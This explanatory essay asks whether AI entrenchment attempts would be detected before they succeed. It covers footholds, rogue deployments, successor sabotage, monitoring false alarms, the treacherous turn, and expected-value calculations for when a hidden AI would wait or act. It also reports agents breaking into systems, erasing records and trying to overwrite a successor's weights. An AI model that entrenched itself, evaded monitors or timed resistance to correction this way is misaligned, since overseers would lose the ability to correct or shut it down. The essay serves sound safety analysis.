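# Whether AI entrenchment attempts would be detected before they succeed

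## What entrenchment is and what it means to detect it in time

AI entrenchment is any action by which an AI system makes its own position or its effects harder for people to reverse later. The usual reason to expect it is that developers plan to correct their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says that training may leave a model with flawed values it is unaware of, and asks for enough human oversight to correct such errors. A model that had flawed values and understood its situation could anticipate being corrected, and almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it stays in operation, keeps the goal and has resources. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, calls these "instrumental" goals because they are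 means to an end, and says they could conflict with human survival even when the end looks harmless. There is a little evidence that models lean this way. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), larger language models were more opposed to imagined futures in which their own preferences had flipped, though opposing a described future is far from acting to prevent it.

### Four kinds

The most familiar kind is the technical foothold: an account, a credential (a password or key that opens a system) or a copy of the model. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical test scenario in which an agent (an AI that carries out tasks on its own) is assigned to analyse server logs. The agent learns that the operators are about to wipe the system and secures itself a way back in before handing over an ordinary report. The scenario is meant to show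 testers what to look for.

*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, defines a rogue deployment as one where the developer's safety measures are absent. Copies of a model might run this way on outside servers, or unmonitored inside the developer's own datacentre. Redwood suspects that external deployments are easier to prevent, since the developer may well notice a model being copied out of its datacentre, but that internal ones are easier to end, since the developer knows where the datacentre is and can switch it off. Looking back on the post later, Buck Shlegeris still thought internal deployments were probably the more important kind for anyone using possibly misaligned agents within a company. As for external deployments, language models have copied themselves between machines in tests, but *Language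 Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a leading model acting on its own would also have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and might need a lot of specialised hardware.

A model can also keep its influence after it is retired by shaping its successors. For example, a model that sorts training examples for its replacement could quietly favour those that would pass on its own preferences. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour by agents, classifies this as "system manipulation". Redwood Research generally expects an AI catastrophe to require many actions, and so to offer many chances to catch it. Sabotage of a successor is the most compelling exception it has heard of, because a few actions might be enough.

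The third kind is control of resources. A purchasing agent might keep prepaid computing time in an account nobody else knows about. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also include elevated permissions and recruited human helpers in this kind, and they think the behaviour can be detected through signs such as unusual permission requests and unexpected network connections.

The last kind of entrenchment works through people. For example, a firm might hand its payroll to an AI assistant and lose the staff who knew the old procedure, so that after a year nobody can switch the assistant off without missing payday. Or users of a companion chatbot might grow so attached to it that they campaign against its withdrawal. Dependence alone is not evidence of entrenchment, since people also depend on doctors and encyclopedias. Anthropic considers reliance on a source healthy if people would stop relying on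 it once it proved unreliable. Dependence becomes entrenchment when people could no longer stop, or would no longer want to, whatever they learned about the source.

Redwood Research distinguishes the end state people want to avoid, such as an AI amassing power, from the earlier event that puts the situation beyond their control and makes that end state likely. Its central example of the earlier event is a rogue deployment. Entrenchment is preparation rather than open takeover, and much of it is far smaller than a rogue deployment.

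Entrenchment also differs from ordinary persistence on a task. The useful test is whether an action would make it harder to stop, retrain or replace the AI later. Retrying a failed download forty times would not, and neither would saving working notes in a folder that the operator provided and can delete.

### Act and motive

The definition doesn't require a plan. An agent can create an account to help with a task, and the account will still exist after the task is over. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, in July 2026, they were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

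Investigators can sometimes establish what an AI did but not why. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, found that OpenAI agents had set up private accounts and erased records while collecting data from 55 websites. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the firm could not tell whether the agents meant to cover their tracks or whether the constraints of a test exercise had produced the behaviour.

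An AI system may become entrenched without any motive that could be detected. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) models a traffic-control system that retrains on congestion its own decisions have shaped. The city comes to rely on it, oversight weakens, and at some point turning the controller off no longer brings back the old traffic. Someone also has to reset policy, reconfigure the signals and recalibrate the sensors. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues more generally that control can pass to a system without the system becoming "evil".

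The act and the motive therefore need separate evidence. Evidence about the act comes from logs, bills and account lists, which people can use to work out what they have to undo. Evidence about the motive comes from the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers) and from how it behaves when testers change what it stands to gain. People can use this second kind to judge whether to expect more such acts and whether to distrust the model's other work. An operator should close a stray account without waiting for proof of motive, but should not treat the account alone as proof of a plot.

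### Five moments

Whether people catch an attempt in time depends on the order of five moments.

1. First trace: the attempt leaves a record or side effect that someone could later find, such as a log entry, a bill or an outage.
2. First notice: a person or a piece of software picks out the trace as odd.
3. Correct understanding: the people responsible work out what the AI has done and how far it reaches.
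4. Effective response: they stop the attempt and undo what it achieved.
5. Point of no return: people can no longer undo the entrenchment at a cost they would accept.

Detection is in time only if the fourth moment comes before the fifth. The first four normally follow one another, but luck can interrupt the sequence, as when an engineer who rebuilds a server for an unrelated reason removes a foothold that nobody saw. This is a good outcome but not detection, and the next attempt will meet the same defences. The timing of the point of no return is separate from this sequence. The AI can bring it forward, and people can sometimes delay it.

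People may notice an incident long before they understand it. In a crisis exercise by RAND, a US policy research organisation, participants advising the President first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Understanding an incident does not guarantee a response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

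The words "at a cost they would accept" matter because an AI's position shouldn't count as reversible just because people could try extreme or unreliable measures against it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do by itself against a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks the electronics below. On Vermeer's illustrative figures, covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might well mistake them for a first strike. Vermeer also judged it unreliable to shut down the internet or release specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.

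*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reserves "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophes such as human extinction, and calls a loss "bounded" if people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. A bounded loss can already be well past the point of no return, because a company will often give up on undoing something long before undoing it becomes impossible. A government facing the same problem might spend more to undo it.

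### An alert on day 2

A hypothetical case shows how the moments can occur at different times. A freight company runs its bookings through an AI agent. On day 0, the agent reads in a shared calendar that the company plans to replace it. It gives itself a second account and begins changing the booking rules so that other systems will work only with its own. The first trace is a log entry showing the new account.

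On day 2 the company's monitoring software flags the account. The alert is one of about 400 that week, nearly all false alarms, and the engineer who glances at it takes it for a glitch. On day 16 someone in finance questions a computing bill. The engineer goes back to the old alert, and together they work out what the agent has been doing. Managers then spend a week arguing over who has the authority to suspend a system that every depot uses. On day 23 they close both accounts and try to restore the old rules.

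But the company keeps its backups for only 20 days, so since day 20 it has had no copy of the rules from before the agent changed them. Rebuilding them by hand would halt deliveries for a month, so the managers decide to accept the altered rules and keep the agent that understands them.

The alert fired on day 2, eighteen days before the point of no return, and the response came on day 23, three days too late. An alert on day 0 would not have saved the company, because the response would still have come on day 21. If the engineer had needed ten days to understand the alert instead of fourteen, the response would have come on day 19, in time. Keeping backups for thirty days would also have worked, even if no one had noticed anything sooner.

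### Monitoring, audits and warnings

The freight company relied on monitoring, which is the continuing review of an AI's actions, and where possible its written reasoning, by software, other AIs or people. An audit is a deliberate investigation of a model or system at one time, looking for hidden aims or unauthorised changes. Monitoring mostly helps people notice a problem sooner. An audit can also do this by finding a foothold that monitoring missed, but people also use audits to work out correctly what an odd trace means, which can be slow. Wijk and colleagues investigated the OpenAI agents after the fact, with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyse, and had to give much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

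A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of innocent activity that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alerts. If the freight company's agent takes 400,000 innocent actions a week and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, the engineer gets 400 false alerts a week. A real alert looks much like the false ones, and people learn to discount them all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control observes that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in live products as "glitches". Stix and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which loose talk of lost control amounts to "crying wolf" and makes people sceptical of real cases.

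A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that shows people a larger danger while they can still respond. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was not sure that another warning shot would come "before it's too late".

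Such a warning helps only if people can recognise it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method for this from military intelligence. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, an indication is documented evidence that it is happening, and the indications together place the world on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research settings. At level 4 incidents are widespread, with measurable harm or signs of deliberate concealment. Level 5 is past the point of no return because corrective measures no longer work, so the scale is useful only if somebody acts on a lower reading. The institute has since applied the method to the incidents of summer 2026, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, and found several of its indicators converging.

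People who have thought about entrenchment disagree about when the five moments would occur. Some think early attempts would be detected, because an AI not yet much more capable than people would leave traces while its work was still easy to undo. Others think a capable AI would foresee this and wait, doing nothing noticeable until people could no longer stop it. A third view is that gradual entrenchment would never look like an attempt, so people could watch every step and find nothing to report.

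## The case that early attempts would give themselves away

People who expect to catch early attempts are mostly thinking of AIs about as capable as skilled humans. Such an AI could not gain lasting power all at once. It would have to build up wealth, influence or weapons, which people find very hard even when nobody is trying to stop them. Redwood Research therefore expects a catastrophe to take many actions, since the only alternative would be a few wildly superhuman ones, which the first very powerful models will probably not be capable of.

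### Many steps, many chances

Suppose people have a probability p of catching any one step. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that getting away with one makes the next no safer. The AI gets away with one step with probability 1 − p, with two steps with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and with n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that people catch at least one step is whatever remains:

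1 − (1 − p)^n

If people have an independent 5% chance of catching each step of an attempt, they will catch a fifty-step attempt about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50) and a five-step attempt about 23% of the time.

| Chance of catching each step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

So a poor monitor can be good enough if the attempt takes many steps. To keep its total risk of exposure under 10% over fifty steps, the AI would have to hold the risk at each step to about 0.2%.

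In this formula, p should be the chance that someone notices a step and also works out what it is. That may be far lower than the chance that software flags the step. The freight company had an alert for two weeks before anyone understood it. The formula should also count only the steps before the point of no return. If people lose the ability to undo a fifty-step attempt after the thirtieth step, the chance of catching it in time falls from 92% to 79%.

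Somebody also has to be looking for these attempts. One way Redwood thinks its picture might be wrong is that a developer might be unable to use its chances to catch them, for example because it has promised customers strict privacy.

Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the Redwood Research post, raises a more serious difficulty, which is that a rogue deployment may be easy to start even though a catastrophe is hard to bring about. An AI with access to its own weights and to computing power might need only a few steps to start a copy of itself that nobody monitors. The copy could then take the many suspicious steps a catastrophe requires with much less risk of detection, so p in the formula would drop partway through. If the first five steps each carried a 5% risk and the other forty-five a 0.1% risk, people would catch the AI 26% of the time instead of 92%.

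Shlegeris thinks such deployments would be very hard to rule out with simple monitoring if a company's models had full access to their weights and plenty of computing power. Redwood therefore wants developers to argue separately that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are in place and that it cannot escape those measures.

The many-steps argument therefore applies much more strongly to an AI that slowly gathers resources than to one that creates an account. But an unauthorized account stays on a company's list until someone removes it, so each review of the list is another chance to find it. If the company reviews its accounts every week, and each review has a 5% chance of exposing the account, the company will more likely than not find it within fourteen weeks.

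That calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, and they probably aren't. A reviewer who passed over the account in the first week because its name looked ordinary will probably pass over it in the second week for the same reason. The fifty steps have the same problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has found a gap that covers every step it takes, such as a kind of activity that nobody examines. People would then catch it only if it hasn't found such a gap, and in that case they would catch it 92% of the time, as before. The overall chance of detection is half of 92%, or 46%, and more steps can't raise it above 50%.

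A gap also makes it hard to tell what a lack of detections means. If an AI has taken fifty such steps and nobody has caught one, the probability that it has a gap rises from 50% to about 93%.

It is an open question how independent the safeguards' failures would be. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven methods of making AI safe through training and design, and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions. They did not analyse monitoring, so their result only suggests that something similar might be true of it.

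*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots. The study had agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic predict whether each of 100 coding tasks would succeed. Before work began, the three agents agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they were told to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were right. Predicting success at coding is different from spotting sabotage by an AI, but a company that used all three models as monitors still should not assume that their judgments were independent.

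Someone who holds the hopeful view can best answer this by relying on different kinds of trace rather than on more steps of the same kind. The freight company's computing bill was useful because the person who questioned it had nothing to do with the monitoring software. Suppose a finance department has a 30% chance of exposing the fifty-step attempt, whether or not the AI has found a gap in the monitoring. The overall chance of detection then rises from 46% to 62%. To avoid detection, an AI would need gaps in several unrelated systems, including some it may not know exist.

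### The rash go first

Even if a careful AI could entrench itself undetected, a careless one might try first and alert people to the danger. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named this idea after a video from an online game in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges in while his team is still planning its assault and gets them all killed.

The idea doesn't require these AIs to be stupid in general. The physicist Pierre Curie fell for a fraudulent psychic, and titotal sees no reason an AI couldn't be excellent at mathematics and hopeless at geopolitics. An AI would find it unusually hard to judge when it is ready to defeat humanity, because getting much of the relevant information requires experiments that risk exposure.

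titotal built some simple simulations to illustrate the point, and warns against treating them as predictions. In the basic version, a thousand AIs secretly want to take over. Each prepares in hiding and then attacks, which reveals it. Each has to guess how many years of preparation would give it good odds of winning, say 80%. The right answer is ten years. The guesses average ten, with a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds of the AIs are within two years of the truth.

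That is excellent accuracy for a forecast of world events, but the lowest of the thousand guesses determines when the first attack comes. Over many runs, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, and it never came close to year ten. With only ten AIs, it most often came at 7.5 years, and the first attacker was still almost always unprepared. The first attack had a decent chance of being on time only when there were three AIs.

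The pattern follows from the earlier formula, with the number of AIs in place of the number of steps. If each AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, the chance that all of them wait long enough is one in eight for three AIs and about one in a thousand for ten.

In reality AIs arrive one after another, and the early ones are worse at planning. titotal therefore ran a second version in which developers release models over five years. Over those five years, the preparation a model needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that attacked 7.6 years too early.

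titotal did find a case in which the AIs win. Here the releases are spread over fifty years, the preparation needed falls from a hundred years to one, and the guesses are much more accurate for their size. The early models are overconfident, but even their overconfident plans run for so many decades that a late model, fast and accurate, is ready before any of them acts. When titotal cut the starting figure from a hundred years to seventy, the first attack was premature again. So the hopeful result fails if AI improves quickly while the early models' errors stay small. titotal considers this possible but unlikely, and concedes that the argument would also fail if an AI went from harmless to unstoppable in one sudden leap.

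In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2022) gives another reason to expect people to notice weaker systems first. He argues that developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out models that hold back. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, he expects people to have already seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often imagines AIs concealing what they can do until they are ready to cause trouble.

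This is a good argument that people will know roughly what AIs can do, but a weaker one that they will know what AIs intend, since a model can do excellent work without revealing that it would like to avoid retraining. Christiano does not claim otherwise, and grants that there may be no "fire alarm" and that a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup.

#### Are models really this overconfident?

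titotal's model needs AIs that decide sensibly on the basis of bad forecasts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found something close to this. They offered models a series of nine coding jobs, with a dollar gained for each success and a dollar lost for each failure, and picked the jobs so that a model would fail about half of them. Every model expected to do better than that, even after a string of failures. Given what they expected, their choices of which jobs to accept were approximately rational. They lost money, or failed to make it, because they expected too much.

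Kaddour and colleagues also found large errors on longer tasks. Agents reviewing finished code predicted that 77% of one model's fixes would work, but 22% did. They predicted 73% for a second model, whose true rate was 35%, and 61% for a third, whose true rate was 27%.

However, overconfidence looks fairly easy to reduce. In the same experiments, agents rated 72% of failed fixes at least 70% likely to work, but that share fell to 45% when they were told to look for bugs. An AI could check its own plans for flaws in the same way. In the job experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned by the fifth offer to accept only about half the jobs, the ideal rate, but it got no better at predicting which jobs it could do. A model like that would make fewer premature attempts but choose them just as badly.

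Barkan and colleagues also found that overconfidence fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but they found no such trend in two other model families. They think models' poor knowledge of their own abilities limits some of the danger for now, but that this knowledge could improve rapidly. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so this protection may already be weaker than these figures suggest.

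Shared errors matter here too, but this time they may help the people on guard. In titotal's simulation, a thousand copies of one model that all make the same guess count as one guesser, which removes most of the advantage of large numbers. But if the shared guess is too optimistic, as the evidence so far suggests it would be, all the copies move early.

#### What a premature attack reveals

titotal's simulations are about open attack. Entrenchment belongs to the hidden phase before it, when the AIs are gathering resources, and the model simply assumes that nobody notices this phase. An AI that attacks too early exposes itself by attacking. An AI that opens a second account too early may expose nothing, because a hasty foothold can look much like a careful one. What the simulations support is the narrower claim that people would probably get a warning while most of the would-be attackers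 were still preparing, and could then go looking for the rest.

The warning might be misleading. The AI that is worst at forecasting is probably bad at attacking too, and titotal admits that a laughable first attempt could give people a false sense of safety. titotal thinks this would matter mainly if rogue AIs were rare, because otherwise a stronger second attempt would follow, and then a third. If they were rare, people would at least have many loyal AIs to help them.

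Careful AIs remain the harder problem. In a hypothetical group of a hundred AIs that each try to entrench themselves, ninety are careless and ten are careful. If people catch 92% of the careless AIs and 5% of the careful ones, they will catch about 83, nearly all of them careless. The monitoring would look successful, but nine or ten of the careful AIs would usually still be in place. A record of catching clumsy attempts is therefore good evidence that some AIs have the motive, but poor evidence about how many attempts got through.

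Developers already rely on judgements of this kind. In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) put the risk of serious sabotage at very low but not negligible, partly because it did not think the model could reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It did not regard its general reassurances as sufficient on their own. In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model had been willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively tried to hide such behaviour. It did not believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence.

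The argument depends heavily on that last judgement. A clean record gives some reassurance while models are bad at hiding misbehaviour, because the misbehaviour people see is then a fair sample of all of it. The same record becomes steadily less reassuring as models get better at hiding, and nothing in it shows when they have improved.

### Short careers and many copies

An AI model may have only months before its developer retrains or replaces it, whereas a human conspirator may have decades. If the model has aims that the developer would remove, it can expect to lose them, or its position, before it is strong enough to act safely. A poor chance now may then look better than none later. This gives even a model with good judgement a reason to make the sort of clumsy attempt that titotal expects from a bad forecaster, such as seizing some computing power without any real plan for keeping it.

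Uneven abilities make a clumsy attempt more likely to fail visibly. A model can be expert at software and still fail to anticipate that someone in accounts checks every invoice over a thousand dollars.

Running many copies at once also increases the number of steps in the formula, and so the chance of detection. A single copy that tries a five-step attempt has a 23% chance of being caught. If ten copies each try it, they take fifty steps in total, and people have a 92% chance of catching at least one copy. Catching one copy also reveals more about the others than catching a human spy reveals about the spy's colleagues, who may have quite different loyalties. Copies of a model share the same weights, so the others may well do what one has done in the same situation. Investigators can test the model in similar situations, search every other copy's logs for the same move, and retrain or withdraw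 all of them.

Knowing what to look for should also raise p. If p rises from 5% to 30%, people would catch even a five-step attempt 83% of the time. titotal suggests that one exposed attack could set off several more, as other AIs with something to hide rush to act before the crackdown.

This argument depends on what people do after they catch the first attempt. On the same figures, if ten copies try the five-step attempt and nobody learns from the failures, seven or eight succeed on average. An engineer who closes one stray account and blames a software glitch removes one foothold and leaves the others. If one copy finds a gap in the monitoring, the other copies share it, and people may never catch a first attempt.

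Frequent replacement also gives a model a reason to hurry only if the model expects its aims to disappear when it is replaced. A model that expects its successor to share its aims loses little by being replaced, so it can keep quiet. It could try to make sure the successor shares them by influencing how the developer trains it.

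## The case that a capable AI would wait until it could not be stopped

A patient AI would behave well while people could still correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An adapted excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with AIs that drive trucks and fly military drones. They make mistakes at first, some deadly. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become less common. People conclude that smarter AIs are safer.

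Then researchers start work on an AI with general intelligence. They test it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), where it grows more cooperative as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects faces a history of false alarms, a clear trend, several large industries and a team that has waited decades for this. The researchers let the AI out of the sandbox, and it turns on them.

Bostrom calls this scenario the treacherous turn. A weak AI cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it begins to reshape the world to suit its own aims, without warning or provocation. The earlier improvement in cooperation was real and reassuring, but it lasted only while the AI was too weak to gain by not cooperating.

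A clean record can't rule out a patient AI with hidden aims, because a safe AI would have a clean record too. Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that a new AI is safe, a 20% chance that it has hidden aims and is careless, and a 10% chance that it has hidden aims and is patient. They watch it for long enough to have a 92% chance of catching a careless AI, and they catch nothing. The chance that it is careless falls to 2%, and the chance that it is safe rises to 86%. But the chance that it is patient also rises, from 10% to 12%.

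Bostrom argues that the idea also covers an AI that does not care about its own survival. If it expects the programmers to replace it with an AI that has similar aims, it may accept being shut down, or even fail on purpose in a way that makes them trust the next version more.

The AI also does not need a plan from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the best way to do that is to give useful answers and earn money. Eventually the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and if it is still weak, it keeps the idea to itself. An audit before that moment would find no hidden aim, because the AI's aim is the one its developers gave it. People could detect the plan only after the AI thought of it and before it acted.

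### "Maybe"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold a more pessimistic version of this view. On the book's website they answer the question *Will there be warning shots?* with "Maybe", but they don't expect one from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They think such an AI would not make a clumsy mistake that let someone switch it off at the last second, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI.

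They doubt that a weaker AI's misbehaviour would be clear enough to serve as a warning. The damage an AI does would not grow in proportion to its intelligence, so there may be no stage at which AIs are both obviously alarming and still harmless. People could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used an AI to make a bioweapon, developers might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

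After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Soares said that people should take the break-in as a warning shot "to not make them smarter", according to WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). That fits the earlier answer, since those agents were not superintelligent. The view is hard to test, because its proponents can attribute any incident to a weak AI and any lack of incidents to a patient one. It does imply that at some level of capability incidents should become rarer even if nobody has made the AIs safer, but developers who saw this would probably credit their own safety work.

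### Whether similar AIs would fail together

titotal's simulations produced early warnings because many AIs guessed separately and the most optimistic one moved first. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects much less variety. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Rivals will copy a method that has worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each model to help build the next.

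Hubinger expects the leading AIs to be either all aligned (pursuing the aims people intended) or all misaligned. If the first advanced model is deceptive and its developer misses this in training, every copy will be deceptive too. The copies could then wait and act together, so that no single copy's failure exposes the rest. They would also have less reason to avoid being replaced, because the next model would probably share their aims.

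Critics replied that similar algorithms need not produce similar aims. Companies train models further on different data for different work, and that extra training may shape a model's aims. Hubinger thinks it mostly directs a general model to a particular task without changing its deeper aims. The critics also pointed out that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical AIs could come into conflict if each cared specifically about what happened to itself.

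The sharpest disagreement was over whether AIs would have to jump suddenly in ability to give no warning. Critics thought they would, since AIs that improve gradually should pass through a stage at which they try to deceive people and fail. A defender of Hubinger's view replied that three abilities could all improve smoothly: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one could take over yet. If AIs gain the last two before the first, none will make a serious attempt to take over until it is likely to succeed. A mutiny can also come without warning, and without any jump in the crew's abilities, because the crew keep quiet until enough of them have joined.

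The critics accepted that a capable AI would wait until it could not be stopped before trying to take over the world, but not that it would wait before deceiving people in general. People constantly deceive one another without waiting until they can rule the world, and the critics questioned why AIs would hold back from anything smaller. One critic made rough, separate estimates of how likely each kind of warning was if progress were steady and the problem remained unsolved. They were 90% for misconduct on the level of embezzlement, 60% for major harm, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

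The events of 2026 support the critics on small misconduct. Hubinger had expected no warning shot for deception, meaning no case of a model in real use causing obvious harm while trying to evade detection. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and some erased records, though perhaps not to hide what they had done. They don't quite fit Hubinger's definition, because OpenAI was still training and testing them. None of this was a failed takeover, so the narrower claim that the first serious attempt will succeed remains untested.

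Small misconduct is the most relevant kind for entrenchment, because an unauthorized account or a hidden store of computing time is much closer to embezzlement than to a coup.

### Acting now or waiting

An AI that wants lasting power has to weigh a poor chance of success now against a better one later. Suppose that success is worth 1 to it and being caught is worth 0, and that its chance of success is 0.1 if it acts now and 0.9 if it acts later. If r is the chance that it survives unchanged until then, the expected value of acting now is 0.1 and the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × r.

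If r is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.45, so the AI waits. If r is 0.05, waiting is worth only 0.045, and the AI does better to act at once, even though it will fail nine times in ten. The two choices are equally good when r is about 11%, so the AI will wait even if it expects its developer to replace or retrain it almost eight times out of nine.

A successor with the same aims makes waiting better still. If the AI does not survive, let q be the chance that its successor shares its aims and can act in its place. Waiting is then worth

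0.9 × (r + (1 − r) × q)

With r at 0.05 and q at 0.5, this comes to about 0.47, and the AI waits again. If q is above one ninth, it waits even when it is certain to be replaced.

Waiting becomes less worthwhile as the number of replacements grows. If each new model has a 50% chance of keeping the aims of the last, the original aims have a 12.5% chance of surviving three replacements, which is just enough to justify waiting, and about a 6% chance of surviving four, which is too low.

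The AI can also choose a date in between. Suppose its chance of success rises by 0.2 a year, from 0.1 now to 0.9 in four years, and no successor shares its aims. The best date to act then depends on how likely the AI is to get through each year unchanged.

| Chance of surviving each year unchanged | Best time to act | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | After four years | 90% |
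| 70% | After two years | 50% |
| 50% | After one year | 30% |
| 30% | Now | 10% |

Frequent retraining therefore protects people in two ways. It may remove the bad aim, and if it doesn't, it pushes the AI to act while its attempt would probably fail.

An AI may also have better options than acting now or waiting. While it is weaker than the rest of the world combined, it might get more of what it wants by trading with people, arguing openly for its values or asking for legal rights. If a deal were worth 0.2 to the AI, it would prefer the deal to both acting now and waiting with r at 0.05.

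Such deals may be hard to strike. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein analyses conflict between people and AIs with broadly human abilities, using a standard model in which wars happen when bargaining fails. He argues that these conflicts are especially likely to involve commitment problems, in which the parties can't rely on each other to keep a bargain. A developer can promise not to retrain a model and later change its mind, and a model that promises good behaviour may break that promise once it is stronger.

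### Small steps that make waiting safer

In the calculation so far, the AI has no control over r. But an AI can raise r by keeping a copy of itself, influencing how its successor is trained or making itself expensive to replace. These are all forms of entrenchment, so an AI that is waiting for power has a reason to entrench itself early.

The AI may even take large risks to raise r. Suppose r is 0.05 and no successor will share the AI's aims, so its best choice is to act now, which is worth 0.1. A small step would raise r to 0.5 and make waiting worth 0.45, but the AI loses everything if people catch it taking that step. The step is still worth taking unless the chance of being caught is above 78%.

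An AI in a safer position would be far more cautious. If r is already 0.9 and a step would raise it only to 0.95, the AI should not take the step if the risk of being caught is above about 5%. An AI that expects its successor to share its aims would also be more cautious, though to a lesser degree. With r at 0.05 and q at 0.5, it would accept a risk of up to 30% to raise r to 0.5, provided that getting caught also meant losing the successor.

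The riskiest attempts should come from AIs that expect to be replaced and have no successor that shares their goals, and people have a good chance of catching those attempts. The freight company's agent behaved this way. When it read that the company planned to replace it, it made itself hard to remove, and it never had to attempt anything bigger.

The calculation also depends heavily on what people do after they find something. If they close a stray account and leave the AI running as before, it no longer loses everything by being caught, and it can try again. A successful step also removes the pressure that led to it. Once r is high, the AI can stop making attempts, and the traces of that one step may be the last useful evidence before it can no longer be stopped.

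A patient AI would avoid open attacks but might still leave early traces of entrenchment, so the view that it would wait and the hope that it would be detected in time conflict less than they seem to. Its behavior would depend on whether its aims last, how well it can estimate its chances of success, and whether its copies can coordinate to wait.

### Aims that outlast a model

An AI whose only goal is to complete its current task has no reason to wait for years. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the July 2026 break-in as an attempt to succeed at a task. According to the post, training an agent to complete tasks gives it goals at several levels: to finish the current task, to do the kinds of thing that have worked before, and to gain abilities that would make it more successful in general.

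Only that last goal gives the agent much reason to plan beyond the task. It is also the sort of goal that developers would instil again whenever they trained a new model the same way. In that case, q could be high even if no model had done anything to protect its aims.

More unusual aims may be less durable. If a model does well in training regardless of its secret aim, training doesn't particularly tend to remove or protect that aim, which may drift as a side effect of other changes. A model that understood this would have to protect its aims deliberately.

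Models have shown some signs of doing this in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a case in which a variant of OpenAI's o1 model tried to overwrite its successor's weights. They grant that people can dismiss such results because the scenarios are contrived and the behaviour is infrequent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which the bad option is to give a successor the model's own values while making the successor appear to evaluators to follow the official specification. Another AI wrote the question, drawing on *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI.

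The paper's main claim is that training models on text about AI can make them behave as the text describes. If so, a model might learn to protect its aims partly from text in which AIs do so. But choosing an option in a written test is weak evidence of what a model would do in real tasks, and neither result shows a hidden aim persisting from one model to the next.

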